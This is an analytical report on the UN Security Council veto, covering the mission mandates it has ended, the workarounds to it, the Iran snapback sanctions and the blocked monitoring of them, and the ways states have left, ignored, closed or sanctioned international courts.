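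A joint veto counts once for each member that casts it, so there are more vetoes than blocked proposals. The totals also exaggerate how often the Soviet Union stopped action on peace and security, because 51 of its vetoes blocked countries from joining the UN. It cast many of these in the early years, when the General Assembly leaned towards the West and the United States could usually win a vote without a veto. Decolonisation changed the UN's membership, and the United States cast its first veto in March 1970. Since then it has vetoed most often to protect Israel.

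France and the United Kingdom have cast no vetoes since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama. China has cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. Vetoes blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest in any decade, and seven in 2024, the most in any year since 1986.

### Mandates that lapse

A veto does the most damage when a body needs the Council's approval to continue. The Council usually creates missions and expert panels for a fixed period, often a year, and they close unless the Council renews them. A single permanent member can therefore close one by vetoing its renewal.

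| Date of veto | Vetoing member | Body that ended | Votes for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 1999 | China | Peacekeeping mission in Macedonia | 13–1–1 |
| 15 June 2009 | Russia | Observer mission in Georgia | 10–1–4 |
| 30 August 2023 | Russia | Expert panel on the Mali sanctions, and the sanctions | 13–1–1 |
| 28 March 2024 | Russia | Expert panel on the North Korea sanctions | 13–1–1 |
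| 30 October 2026 | Russia | Mission in Western Sahara | 11–1–3 |

The North Korean case shows that the effect of a veto depends heavily on what happens if the Council passes no new resolution. The Council's sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons have no end date, so Russia could not remove them alone. But the panel that investigated breaches of those sanctions needed a new mandate every year. It had been looking into arms that North Korea was suspected of supplying to Russia for the war in Ukraine. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and it closed at the end of April 2024, leaving the sanctions in force without the Council's own investigators. In September 2026 Russia and China also vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

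The UN mission in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco largely controls, had monitored a ceasefire since 1991. It was also meant to prepare a referendum on the territory's future, which never took place. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two votes on 30 October 2026, the day before the mission's mandate was due to end. The American draft would have ended the peacekeeping mission in April 2027, replaced it with a political one and endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the existing mandate by a year. Three members voted for that draft, the United States voted against it and eleven abstained. Because the draft fell short of the nine votes needed to pass, the American vote against it did not count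 as a veto.

Both drafts would have kept the mission for at least another six months, but the members could not agree on how to continue it, and it ended at midnight on 31 October. Within days it was preparing to send staff home and close about a dozen sites, according to the Associated Press's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026). Russia's ambassador blamed the members that had not supported his draft. But Russia had just blocked the only draft with enough votes to pass, and the United States could have vetoed Russia's draft even if the eleven members that abstained had voted for it.

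A permanent member can also use a mission's renewal deadline to press a separate demand. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia while demanding that peacekeepers from states outside the International Criminal Court be exempt from prosecution there. The Council kept the mission going with short extensions, and in July it granted a one-year exemption.

When a mandate instead continues by default, the veto protects the mission. When the Council created the UN mission in Kosovo in 1999, it decided that the mission would continue after its first year unless the Council decided otherwise. The United States, Britain and France have since recognised Kosovo as independent, but they cannot close the mission without Russia's consent. An open-ended mandate may keep a mission running long after it has stopped being useful, but it requires an objector to win a vote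 to end the mission.

### Ways round the veto

The oldest workaround is *Uniting for Peace*, a resolution the General Assembly adopted in November 1950 after a Soviet veto blocked the Council over Korea. It lets the Assembly take up a crisis when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Nine Council members can refer the matter, and the veto does not apply because the referral is procedural. The Assembly can also convene an emergency session by majority vote. It can recommend collective measures, including force, but cannot order them.

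Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much the General Assembly can do after a veto. Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on the Suez crisis on 30 October, and the Soviet Union vetoed one on its intervention in Hungary five days later. The Council sent both matters to the Assembly. The Assembly created the first UN peacekeeping force for Suez, and British and French troops left Egypt before the end of the year. The Soviet Union ignored the Assembly and kept its troops in Hungary. The procedure was the same, but the United States was putting heavy financial pressure on Britain over Suez, and nobody was prepared to risk a war with the Soviet Union over Hungary.

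The Council has made eight such referrals, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly deplored Russia's invasion and later recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set up in 2023. The Assembly can also act without this procedure, as it did in 2016 when it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria after Russia had repeatedly blocked the Council. Such records do not stop a war, though they may matter in later trials or settlements.

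The second workaround, adopted in April 2022, requires the Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the proposal, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among its 83 sponsors. States that cast a veto do not have to explain it, but through 2025 they always chose to speak. Even so, Security Council Report finds that the rule has not reduced use of the veto.

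In a debate on the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, the Assembly's president acknowledged that the rule "cannot substitute for effective" Council action, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. The Assembly held its debate on Western Sahara on 10 November, when the mission was already closing. The EU's ambassador complained that the withdrawal was hasty and lacked an adequate transition, according to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026).

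States have also tried to limit the veto through voluntary promises. France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states now support this. A broader code of conduct has 130 supporters, including France and the United Kingdom. China, Russia and the United States, which cast all the vetoes of the past three decades, have not signed it.

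The third workaround replaced a body that the veto had ended. In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to report on breaches of the North Korea sanctions. Its first report, in May 2025, covered the arms and troops North Korea sent to help Russia. The veto therefore did not stop detailed public reporting, and Russia cannot shut down the new team.

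But the team has no UN mandate, and its members are all allies or close partners of the United States. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which slowed its work but made its findings harder to dismiss as partisan. Thompson's argument about outside approval applies here too, since people learn less from an accusation when only the accuser's allies endorse it.

### Useless, or the price of keeping the powers in

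Critics of the veto can point to cases in which the Council was most needed and a permanent member helped block a response to its own use of force. Britain and France did this over Suez, the Soviet Union over Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, the United States over Grenada and Panama, and Russia over Ukraine. Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that all fourteen other members supported, and Algeria's ambassador opened his speech by asking Palestinians for forgiveness, as TRT World reported.

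On this view, the Council restrains only states that have neither a veto nor a protector with one. It may even do harm, because a government that can rely on a veto has less to fear from breaking the rules. The number of vetoes cast also understates the problem, since members often drop or weaken a draft when they expect a veto. Security Council Report says the threat of a veto helped prevent meaningful action in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan.

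Defenders of the veto reply that the great powers would soon have left a Council that could outvote them. The experience of the League of Nations offers some support for this. In February 1933 its Assembly condemned Japan's conduct in Manchuria by 42 votes to 1, under a rule that did not count the votes of the parties to the dispute. Japan announced its withdrawal the next month. No permanent member has ever left the UN, even during the worst years of the Cold War. The five have had a place to meet in every crisis since 1945, and they have jointly approved sanctions and peacekeeping missions that none of them opposed strongly enough to block.

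Nuclear weapons strengthen this argument. If a majority could have ordered the other members to use force against the Soviet Union or the United States, obeying might have caused a far worse war than the one the order was meant to stop. The veto at least makes it clear in advance that the Council will not give such an order. The Soviet Union also learned the value of its veto in 1950, when it was boycotting the Council and so could not block the authorisation of force to defend South Korea. It returned that August.

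The historical record cannot show whether the veto keeps powerful states in the UN, because the UN has always had one. The League of Nations is a poor comparison. The United States never joined, even though most League decisions required unanimity, and Germany left in 1933 without having lost a vote like the one that preceded Japan's departure. The permanent members may also stay in the UN for other reasons, such as prestige or the fear that their rivals would run it without them. The threats in 1945 that there would be no Charter without the veto are also weak evidence. Senator Tom Connally had good reason to sound immovable, and the smaller states never tested whether he meant it.

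Counting vetoes does not help much either. There may be few vetoes in a decade because the five permanent members agreed, or because nobody proposed anything that one of them would block. Frequent vetoes may partly reflect drafts that their sponsors expected to fail and put to a vote to embarrass an opponent, as Russia has alleged. The two readings also measure success differently. The veto may have both kept the great powers in the UN and prevented the Council from restraining them, in which case the disagreement is about which effect matters more.

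## The sanctions on Iran that were designed to escape the veto

In 2015 the Security Council adopted a rule that diplomats call the snapback, under which a veto would help restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Iran had just agreed with the five permanent members and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that the Council had been imposing since 2006. The Council unanimously endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Resolution 2231. If Iran broke the agreement, the sanctions could return, and neither Russia nor China could veto their return.

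Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025. Most Council members accept that the sanctions returned, but China and Russia do not. Those two have kept the Council from monitoring whether states comply with the sanctions.

### How the snapback works

The procedure begins outside the Council, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains:

1. A participant in the deal that believes another is in "significant non-performance" can take the matter to a joint commission of the participants. The dispute process there can last up to 35 days.
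2. If the dispute remains unresolved, the participant may notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member can propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions come back into force without any further decision.

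Under the snapback, keeping sanctions suspended requires nine votes and no veto, while imposing them does not. If Britain gave notice and the other fourteen members wanted to continue the relief, Britain could veto their resolution and the sanctions would return. Germany could also give notice, but without a veto of its own it would need a permanent member to veto the resolution or at least seven members to decline to support it.

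By accepting this default rule, Russia and China temporarily gave up their usual means of protecting Iran. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file unless a state had used the snapback.

The first attempt to use the snapback failed. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, so the sanctions stayed suspended. The American veto did not help, because the other members never accepted that the 30-day clock had started. Resolution 2231 specified what would happen after a valid notice, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a notice was valid.

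### How the sanctions returned

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent purity. The deal allowed 3.67 per cent, and weapons need about 90. In June Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the UN. Britain, France and Germany offered to extend Resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They said Iran did not accept.

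On 28 August the three governments notified the Council. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit. They had to act before the snapback expired with the resolution in October, and they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's monthly presidency on 1 October.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, proposed the required resolution to continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The resolution failed for lack of votes, so nobody had to veto it. On 28 August China and Russia had proposed their own draft, which would have extended Resolution 2231 by six months to leave more time for diplomacy. It also failed, on 26 September, by 4 votes to 9 with 2 abstentions.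 The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They include a ban on uranium enrichment and restrictions on arms, finance and shipping.

The snapback still made a difference, even though a majority wanted the sanctions back. Under the ordinary rules, the nine members that voted against relief would have been just enough to pass new sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

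### The argument over the notice

Russia told the Council on 26 September that there had been no snapback and would be none, the UN reported. It gave fuller reasons at a June 2026 meeting recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). Russia argued that Britain, France and Germany had broken the deal and so could not invoke it, and that they had skipped the dispute process. On this view, their letter was not a valid notice, the vote of 19 September had no legal effect, and all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. China added that the Council had never reached a consensus on whether the three were entitled to use the snapback. Iran complained that the Europeans had failed to deliver the deal's economic benefits after the American withdrawal and had kept some of their own sanctions.

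Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. France pointed out that the Council had clearly rejected continuing sanctions relief, and that the UN Secretariat and the IAEA had treated the old resolutions as in force ever since.

China's objection is the weakest of these, because a snapback that needed consensus before it could start would have given the veto back to Russia and China. The complaint about the dispute process is stronger. The three governments opened that process in January 2020 but then suspended it, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether this was enough. Russia's claim that the Europeans had lost their rights resembles the objection that defeated the United States in 2020, but the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal, which the Europeans never did.

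The vote of 19 September cannot settle the argument, because it would have no effect if the notice was invalid. No judge can decide whether the notice was valid, so each government has followed its own reading. The Secretariat restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees the sanctions. Russia says this breached the Secretariat's duties under the Charter.

### How China and Russia stopped the monitoring

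The Council had set up two bodies to support the original sanctions. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in 2006, consists of all fifteen Council members. It maintains the list of sanctioned people and companies, considers requests for exemptions and must report to the Council every 90 days. A panel of experts investigated breaches. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the panel, unlike the committee, had a fixed term.

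In March 2026 the United States held the Council's presidency and tried to revive the committee's reporting. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the draft report apparently stated that the committee had held no meetings since September but had let through nine requests to exempt assets from the freeze. China and Russia held that the committee no longer existed, but they used its procedure to object to the draft. Because the committee adopts reports by consensus, their objection meant there was no report to present.

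China and Russia could not stop the Council from meeting about the committee, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March the Council adopted the agenda for such a meeting by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and the count was the same in June. But in April they apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They also rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel, who numbered eight, diplomats told The National.

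The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, and the United States proposed extending it for another year. On 17 September, eleven members voted for the draft, Pakistan and Somalia again abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The panel had no members, so its mandate would now end before it had begun work. The mandate would have lapsed without a vote, but adopting the draft would have meant a new Council decision recognising the panel, which helps to explain why Russia and China vetoed it rather than abstaining.

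| Part of the system | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions | Return unless the Council votes to continue the relief | Returned |
| Council meetings about the committee | Nine votes, no veto | Went ahead |
| Exemptions from the asset freeze | Pass unless a committee member objects | Nine passed by March 2026 |
| Committee reports | Consensus | Blocked |
| Changes to the sanctions list | Consensus | Blocked |
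| Choice of experts | The Secretariat proposes and the committee must agree | All candidates rejected |
| The panel's mandate | Ends unless the Council renews it, subject to the veto | Ended |
| The committee's chair | Agreement among all fifteen Council members | Seat left empty |

China and Russia protested over each exemption request but did not block any. They had little reason to, since exemptions loosen the sanctions.

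The drafters protected the return of the sanctions from obstruction but left rules that let any permanent member stop the monitoring. The snapback therefore restored legal duties without restoring anyone who could investigate breaches for the Council. As with the WTO's appeal judges, nobody outside the deadlocked body could appoint the panel's experts. It might have helped to let the panel's mandate run as long as the sanctions did, and to have the Secretary-General appoint the experts if the committee failed to agree on them. China and Russia could not then have kept the experts from starting work, though they might still have refused to cooperate with them.

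### The dispute spreads to the other committees

The Council has many other committees and working groups, and elected members chair nearly all of them. Each year the current and incoming elected members agree on a list of chairs, then send it to the five permanent members for approval. Because governments treat the list as a package, a dispute over one chair can hold up the rest. The Council aims to settle the list by 1 October of the year before the chairs take up their posts, but it has never met that date.

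In 2025, members did not agree on who would chair the Council's subsidiary bodies until 29 May. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) recounts how the following year's talks went worse. The United States first opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti sanctions committee, apparently because of tension between the two countries' presidents, and Colombia gave it up in December 2025. The talks then stalled over the Iran committee, because China and Russia would not accept a list of chairs that included it and Britain, France and the United States insisted on including it.

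Colombia suggested that the members agree verbally on a chair for the Iran committee, which would then meet and appoint that person itself under a 1998 rule. The Council could then publish a list of the other committees' chairs without mentioning Iran. Britain, France and the United States, which had opposed separating the Iran committee from the package, dropped their objection. China and Russia were apparently uncomfortable because the plan still required the committee to meet.

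On 19 August 2026 the ten elected members and the five due to join them jointly protested that this was the longest such delay in the Council's history. They did not name the members responsible, but Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, told Massoud in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that Russia was retaliating for the return of the sanctions, with implicit Chinese support. Russia had accused the Europeans in June of holding the Council hostage by insisting on the Iran committee. Both camps were using the other committees as leverage, though by the summer only China and Russia had turned down a compromise that most members accepted. The Council had still not agreed on the chairs by mid-September.

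A stopgap rule kept the committees from closing altogether. Members had agreed in 2023 that if they had not chosen chairs by 1 January, the Council's president would do all the chairs' work during January. They first used the rule in 2025 and informally let later presidents carry on. But the presidency changes every month, and presidents have done only the most urgent tasks, because they have their own work and because some members think there would be less pressure to settle the dispute if the committees ran normally.

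The presidency also passes to the states that object. China held it in May 2026 and declined to circulate the Iran committee's draft report, so Colombia had to circulate it in June. Other sanctions committees have gone without briefings from UN agencies. The working group on children and armed conflict aims to adopt conclusions on 14 country reports every two years. It adopted conclusions on one in 2025, after that year's delay, and had a backlog of seven.

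Security Council Report considers several changes:

- Chairs who remain on the Council could keep their posts, so that members would negotiate only over the vacant ones.
- Each committee could have a vice-chair who stays on the Council for the following year and takes over if the chair's seat is empty.
- The Council could fill the posts by alphabetical order, regional rotation or a random draw.
- The Council could spell out what its president must do as an interim chair, and for how long.

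Keeping existing chairs or promoting vice-chairs would have spared most committees the deadlock in 2026, but the Iran committee had neither a chair nor vice-chairs. A random draw could have given it a chair, but only if members first agreed to include it in the draw, which was the point in dispute. These changes would therefore do more to contain such a deadlock than to end it. They would also remove the leverage that both camps have been using, which may be one reason members have not adopted them.

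### After the veto

On 1 October 2026 Britain told the General Assembly that the panel "will no longer operate" but that the sanctions remained fully in force, according to the British foreign ministry (FCDO) text *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States announced at the same meeting that it would set up an independent multinational panel. The United States did not say how the panel would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. The group that already monitors the North Korea sanctions outside the UN is an obvious model for the new panel.

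The American ambassador also claimed that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. A UN panel could have investigated this kind of accusation. Like the North Korea group, a panel organised by the United States would struggle to persuade doubters, especially because the United States had been at war with Iran that year.

The IAEA still reports on Iran's nuclear programme and does not depend on the sanctions panel, but it needs Iran to let its inspectors in. On 27 October its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran had not given the access needed to verify its declared nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The one exception was the Bushehr power plant, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Russia and China had voted against the agenda for that meeting too, and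 lost 11 to 2.

Neither side has changed its position since. In November the G7, a group of seven large Western-aligned economies, promised to keep applying the restored sanctions, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). On 2 December Iran wrote to the UN that the Secretary-General had no right to keep reporting on an expired resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

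### A test overtaken by a war

The United States and Israel began a new series of strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran attacked countries across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that left the nuclear questions for a later deal. Because the bombing, an American blockade of Iranian ports and national sanctions overlapped, nobody can isolate how the restored UN sanctions affected Iran's conduct. The loss of inspections is not good evidence against the UN sanctions, because Iran had suspended its cooperation before the Europeans gave notice.

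It is also unclear whether the threat of the snapback deterred Iran in the deal's early years. Iran began to exceed the limits only after the American withdrawal, which is consistent with deterrence. But until then Iran was also receiving the sanctions relief it had bargained for, which may have been reason enough to comply.

This case also does not show that a permanent member will always obstruct the monitoring of sanctions it could not veto. Russia had used Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, so it had its own reasons to keep experts away from its dealings with Iran. It also had an arguable legal objection to the notice. If Russia and China had accepted the notice as valid, they might have let the committee and the panel return along with the sanctions.

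## Courts that powerful states have left, ignored or sanctioned

China and Russia used the Security Council's voting rules to stop the UN's monitoring of the Iran sanctions. States have also defeated courts in four ways that require no vote on the court's judges or budget.

| Method | Main example | What the court loses | Whose help the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent | France and the United States at the International Court of Justice | Future cases against that state | Nobody's |
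| Ignoring a ruling | China and the South China Sea award | Compliance | Nobody's, unless others try to enforce the ruling |
| Closing the court | Zimbabwe and the Southern African tribunal | Its judges and its mandate | The other governments' |
| Cutting off people and supplies | The United States and the International Criminal Court | Money, services and partners | Banks and suppliers that fear American penalties |

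A state that withdraws its consent or ignores a ruling protects only itself, and the court stays open to everyone else. But closing a court or depriving it of services can stop it from working for all its members.

### Withdrawing consent to be sued

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. A state can consent in advance by declaring that it accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, or by joining a treaty that lets the Court decide disputes about it. The state can cancel either kind of consent, usually after a notice period.

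In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France replied that its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded matters of national defence, and it refused to appear. In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on the two countries while the case continued. France tested anyway that summer, cancelled its declaration in January 1974, and tested again later that year.

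The cancellation came too late to affect this case, because the Court keeps its power over any case filed while the consent is in force. But France had announced that after 1974 it would test only underground. In December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that this promise bound France and left nothing to decide. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand could not use the cancelled declaration to bring a new case, so it asked the Court to reopen the old one. The Court refused, because the old case concerned tests in the atmosphere. The cancellation had protected France and done it little harm, since foreign anger was mostly about the tests. France has never restored the declaration, though it has accepted some later cases individually, including one Djibouti brought in 2006.

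In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it at the International Court of Justice over the Contra war, the United States announced that, effective immediately, its 1946 declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction would not cover disputes with Central American states for two years. But the declaration promised six months' notice of termination, and the Court held the United States to that promise. The United States argued that the Court had no business judging a continuing armed conflict. It also complained that, because fewer than a third of states accepted compulsory jurisdiction, it could be sued by countries that were otherwise hard to sue. It withdrew from the case in January 1985 and cancelled the whole declaration that October, this time with six months' notice. The Court still ruled against it in June 1986, but the American veto in the Security Council prevented enforcement.

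The United States remained bound by treaties that give the Court jurisdiction over disputes, and it has left several of these after other states sued it under them. In 2005 it left the protocol under which Germany and Mexico had sued over prisoners on death row. On 3 October 2018, in a case under a 1955 friendship treaty, the Court unanimously ordered it to exempt medicine, food and aircraft safety parts from its sanctions on Iran. The same day the United States announced that it would end that treaty and leave a protocol on diplomatic relations, which Palestine had just invoked over the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem.

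Iran's case continued, and in 2021 the Court confirmed that it had jurisdiction. In 2023, in an older case under the same treaty, the Court found that the United States had unlawfully let American courts seize the assets of Iranian companies. The withdrawals protect the United States only from later suits, and they also take away its own right to sue. The United States had used that right after Iranian militants seized its embassy in Tehran in 1979, relying on both protocols and the 1955 treaty to take Iran to the Court.

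States keep bringing the International Court of Justice disputes about borders, genocide and the use of force, but only about 75 of the UN's 193 members accept its compulsory jurisdiction. The United Kingdom is the only one of the Security Council's five permanent members that does.

### Ignoring the South China Sea award

China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, inside a line of dashes on its maps. In January 2013 the Philippines challenged this claim under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. The convention makes arbitration compulsory but lets members exclude certain subjects. In 2006 China had excluded disputes over sea boundaries, historic title and military activities. It argued that the Philippine case was really about these subjects, and about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover.

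China refused to take part, but under the convention a party cannot stop a case by staying away. The Philippines chose one of the five arbitrators, and because China chose none, the president of the convention's permanent tribunal in Hamburg named the other four. The Philippines paid China's share of the expenses as well as its own.

In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every point:

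- China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside the line beyond what the convention gives every coastal state.
- None of the Spratly Islands was capable of supporting a 200-mile economic zone.
- China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island in the Philippine zone.

They did not decide who owned any of the islands.

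China called the award null and void and attacked the appointments, pointing out that the official who made them was Japanese. Appointing an arbitrator for a state can therefore give it grounds to call the tribunal biased.

China could ignore the award without leaving the convention, because the convention provides no body to enforce awards. Leaving would have taken a year and deprived it of benefits such as its contracts to explore for minerals on the deep seabed. China could also have vetoed any Security Council resolution on the matter.

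China kept its outposts, and its coast guard still drives Filipino boats away from disputed reefs. It made one temporary concession, letting Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016. Rodrigo Duterte, who became president of the Philippines two weeks before the ruling, had set it aside in the hope of Chinese investment. He might have regained access to the shoal without a ruling, but having one gave him something to concede in return.

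The consequences for China have come more slowly. The United States endorsed the award's main findings in 2020, and several other governments have cited the award when protesting against Chinese claims. The next Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., relied on it again, and in 2023 he gave American forces access to four more bases. It is hard to know how much of this followed from the award, because China's neighbours would have objected to Chinese ships using water cannon even if no tribunal had ruled.

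The tribunal had been set up for a single case and had finished its work, so China could not disable it afterwards by keeping its seats empty. The procedure also survived, and Ukraine used it to bring a case against Russia two months after the award.

### Closing the Southern African tribunal

Zimbabwe was poor and in economic collapse when it helped to end a court, so a state does not have to be a great power to do this if its neighbours go along.

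The Southern African Development Community (SADC), then a group of fifteen states, had a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, where individuals could sue their own governments after trying their national courts. Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, sued Zimbabwe there in 2007, and 77 others later joined him. Zimbabwe had amended its constitution to let the government take farmland and to bar the owners from challenging the seizures in court. In November 2008 the Tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to justice, had discriminated by race and owed them compensation.

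Zimbabwe did not comply. In 2009 and 2010 the Tribunal reported this to the Summit of SADC's heads of state and government, which was responsible for acting on such reports. Zimbabwe replied that the Tribunal had no authority over it because too few states had ratified the Tribunal's protocol. But the members had amended the SADC treaty in 2001 so that the protocol needed no separate ratification. The leaders began to dismantle the Tribunal instead of penalising Zimbabwe.

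| Date | What the leaders did |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | Ordered a review of the Tribunal and stopped it from taking new cases |
| May 2011 | Extended the suspension and refused to reappoint or replace judges, although the review had found the Tribunal lawful |
| August 2012 | Decided on a new protocol that would limit the court to disputes between states |
| August 2014 | Adopted that protocol at a summit in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe |

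Zimbabwe might have been able to block the reappointment of the Tribunal's judges alone, as the United States later did at the WTO, because the SADC Summit works by consensus and the judges' terms were running out. It didn't need to, because no other SADC government insisted on keeping the court. Those governments also faced claims from their own citizens and from foreign investors, which probably gave them as much reason to close it as loyalty to President Mugabe did. At the WTO, by contrast, some 130 members keep asking for judicial appointments to resume.

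Zimbabwe therefore escaped any regional penalty. In 2013 South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld enforcement of the Tribunal's order that Zimbabwe pay the farmers' legal costs, and in 2015 a house Zimbabwe owned in Cape Town went to auction. Zimbabwe promised white farmers $3.5 billion in 2020, but through a domestic settlement made while it was trying to mend relations with foreign lenders. It has paid very little of the money.

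Some of the other governments faced legal challenges for their part in closing the Tribunal. In 2018 the South African Constitutional Court held that President Zuma had acted unlawfully in joining the suspension and signing the new protocol, and South Africa withdrew its signature the next year. In 2016 arbitrators found that Lesotho had wronged mining investors by helping to close the Tribunal while they were suing Lesotho, but Singapore's courts annulled the award. None of this reopened the Tribunal, because one state cannot appoint regional judges by itself. The new protocol still lacked the ratifications it needed years later, so Southern Africa has neither the old court nor its weaker replacement.

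### American sanctions on court officials

The United States never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). President Clinton signed the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, but President George W. Bush renounced the signature, as ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports. As a non-member, the United States has no consent to withdraw, no dues to withhold and no vote on the judges, and has instead used its hold over banks and technology companies to pressure the court.

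The United States first sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in 2020. That March the court's appeal judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan, a member state. The investigation could cover alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. President Trump signed a sanctions order in June, and in September his government sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior colleagues. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give American conduct a lower priority. He cited limited resources and the gravity of those groups' crimes. The United States got much of what it wanted, but only after it had lifted the sanctions, so it is unclear whether they contributed.

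In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. On 6 February 2025, soon after returning to office, Trump signed a new order. It covers anyone who helps the court to pursue Americans, or citizens of American allies that have not accepted its jurisdiction. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* traces how the list grew:

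| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Khan |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges |
| 20 August 2025 | Two more judges and two deputy prosecutors |
| 4 September 2025 | Palestinian rights groups |
| 18 December 2025 | Further individuals |
| August 2026 | More court officials, according to reports |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

A sanctioned person loses more than the right to visit the United States. The French judge Nicolas Guillou immediately lost his Visa and Mastercard services and his access to Google and Amazon, according to IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026). Judges cannot easily ignore this risk in their work, even though their terms and salaries are secure. The protections that Dunoff and Pollack considered, such as secret votes and single terms, were designed to prevent pressure through reappointment and do not protect a judge's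 access to banking.

### Sanctions on the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court (ICC) on its sanctions list, which froze the court's property within American reach and barred Americans from giving it money, goods or services without a licence. The listing also affects dollar payments between foreigners, because these usually pass through a bank in the United States. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, promised to continue the campaign "to dismantle the ICC, piece by piece".

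The US Treasury issued four licences with the listing. They cover the court's general operations and the winding down of contracts, its software and cloud services, its pensions, and some dealings with detainees. The broadest licence expires on 7 April 2027. Until then, members can pay their contributions and the court can pay for salaries, rent, insurance and other services, according to Libnanews' *CPI*. The State Department presented these months as time for the members to address American concerns, according to Jimenez Martinez's *Regret Is Not a Defence* (2026). The licence therefore sets a deadline for bargaining and also gives companies time to end their dealings with the court in an orderly way.

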